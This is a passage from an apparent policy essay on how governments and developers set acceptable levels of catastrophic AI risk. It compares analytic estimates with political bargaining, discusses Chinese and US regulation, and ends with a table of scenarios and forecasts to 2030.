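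Each government therefore has a reason to accept too much risk. About 340 million of the world's 8 billion people are American. If the benefits of a risky model went entirely to Americans and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a government that counted only American deaths would accept more than 20 times as much risk as a government that counted all deaths.

China has regulated AI for years, according to an article in Lawfare. Every public-facing service that generates content must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, and over 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Companies and officials often say that strict rules would hand China the lead, but China's example suggests that a country can review models before release and still compete. It doesn't show that China limits catastrophic risk, because content controls may do little to stop a model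 from helping to build a weapon.

### Whether the choice is a false one

Someone could reject the question of what risk level is acceptable, and argue that analysts should estimate what each option would cost and how many people it would kill, then let politicians choose. The National Academy panel did roughly this in 1984, when it calculated the travel hours per life saved and left the speed limit on rural interstates to Congress.

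The division is attractive but hard to maintain. Analysts make value judgements before politicians see the analysis, for example when they pick a baseline for marginal risk or decide how much to discount future deaths. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that supporters of risk-based rules mostly don't acknowledge these judgements. Politicians often choose without a full account of the options, as Iowa's legislators did.

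A government or company that refuses to state a limit on risk still has one. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer with a vague framework will still operate with some tolerance for risk. Leaving the limit unstated makes it harder for anyone to object to it.

The choice between analysis and bargaining is in one sense false, since any real limit will involve both, but the mix varies widely. EPA's published estimates predicted most of its decisions, while no published estimate explains the change from 90 days to 30. The useful question is whether the people who bargain must see the analysis and respond to it in public.

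### Whether fair bargaining is what ethics requires

On a more ambitious view, bargaining can itself be the ethical method. Since measurement can't settle moral disagreements about risk, the most justifiable limit may be one that everyone affected could agree on through a fair process. Budish (2021) leans this way in *AI’s Risky Business*, preferring discussion among all the groups affected to "the false certainty of quantification". The participants at the Paris summit also thought that the public should help set thresholds, because how safe is safe enough depends on values.

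The view fits fair exchange and contractualism well. It requires that people who bear a risk have a voice, accurate information and some power to refuse. The negotiations in Washington meet none of these conditions for most of the people affected. About 96% of the people an extinction-level failure would kill are not American, and future generations have no representative anywhere. Trippenbach and colleagues found that optimism about AI was concentrated among men and the better off. These groups also tend to be overrepresented among the people who make such decisions.

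Fair bargaining also has practical limits. Jackson and colleagues report that wide participation can make an agreement more legitimate but also harder to reach, and gives more people a chance to apply pressure. Their workshop considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which needs governments to agree on its summaries, but noted that the panel's projections have historically understated the pace of change. A fair process can also reach a bad answer if everyone involved is misinformed, as the legislators of 1987 probably were. The ethical case for bargaining therefore supports changing how Washington bargains.

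### Signs to watch for

Four developments would lead to different kinds of limit.

| If this happens | Expect | Observable signs |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes nothing | Officials and companies settle each model privately | Letters to single companies, lists of approved partners, an unpublished framework |
| Congress passes a law under threat of a veto | A traded limit that states severity but no probability | Figures copied from California, concessions on state laws, long delays before duties begin |
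| A law obliges a regulator to publish reasons that courts can review | Analysis gains weight over several years | Published risk estimates, a stated probability, rulings that send decisions back |
| An AI disaster kills many people | Quick and strict rules, without much weighing of costs | Emergency halts, a law within about 18 months, text taken from a bill that already exists |

The first two are the most likely in the near term. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and many members want to regulate AI, but the president prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that the veto will push Congress towards a modest law. Such a law could also pass as part of a bill that both sides need, as the speed limit changes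 did.

A number in a statute is weak evidence that analysis determined the threshold, since legislators can borrow it from another bill, as California's apparently did. Better evidence would be a threshold that includes a probability as well as a severity, with a published explanation of how officials chose it. Analysis is probably having some effect if a limit changes after new test results, but probably not if it changes after an election or a meeting with executives.

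A duty to publish reasons is the most important sign to watch, because in several other industries it came before numerical thresholds. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. External safety audits will provide an earlier test. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the auditors. Publishing the auditors' findings would let outsiders compare them with the government's decisions. If only officials and companies see the findings, the audits will mostly inform private bargaining.

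A federal law that defines catastrophe by its severity, as California's does, seems more likely than not by the end of 2030. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that any American law or regulation will state a maximum probability of catastrophe by then. For that to happen, Congress would have to create a regulator, and researchers would have to develop a test that courts accept. A deadly accident would make both outcomes more likely, but it would raise the chance of a ban or an emergency halt by more.
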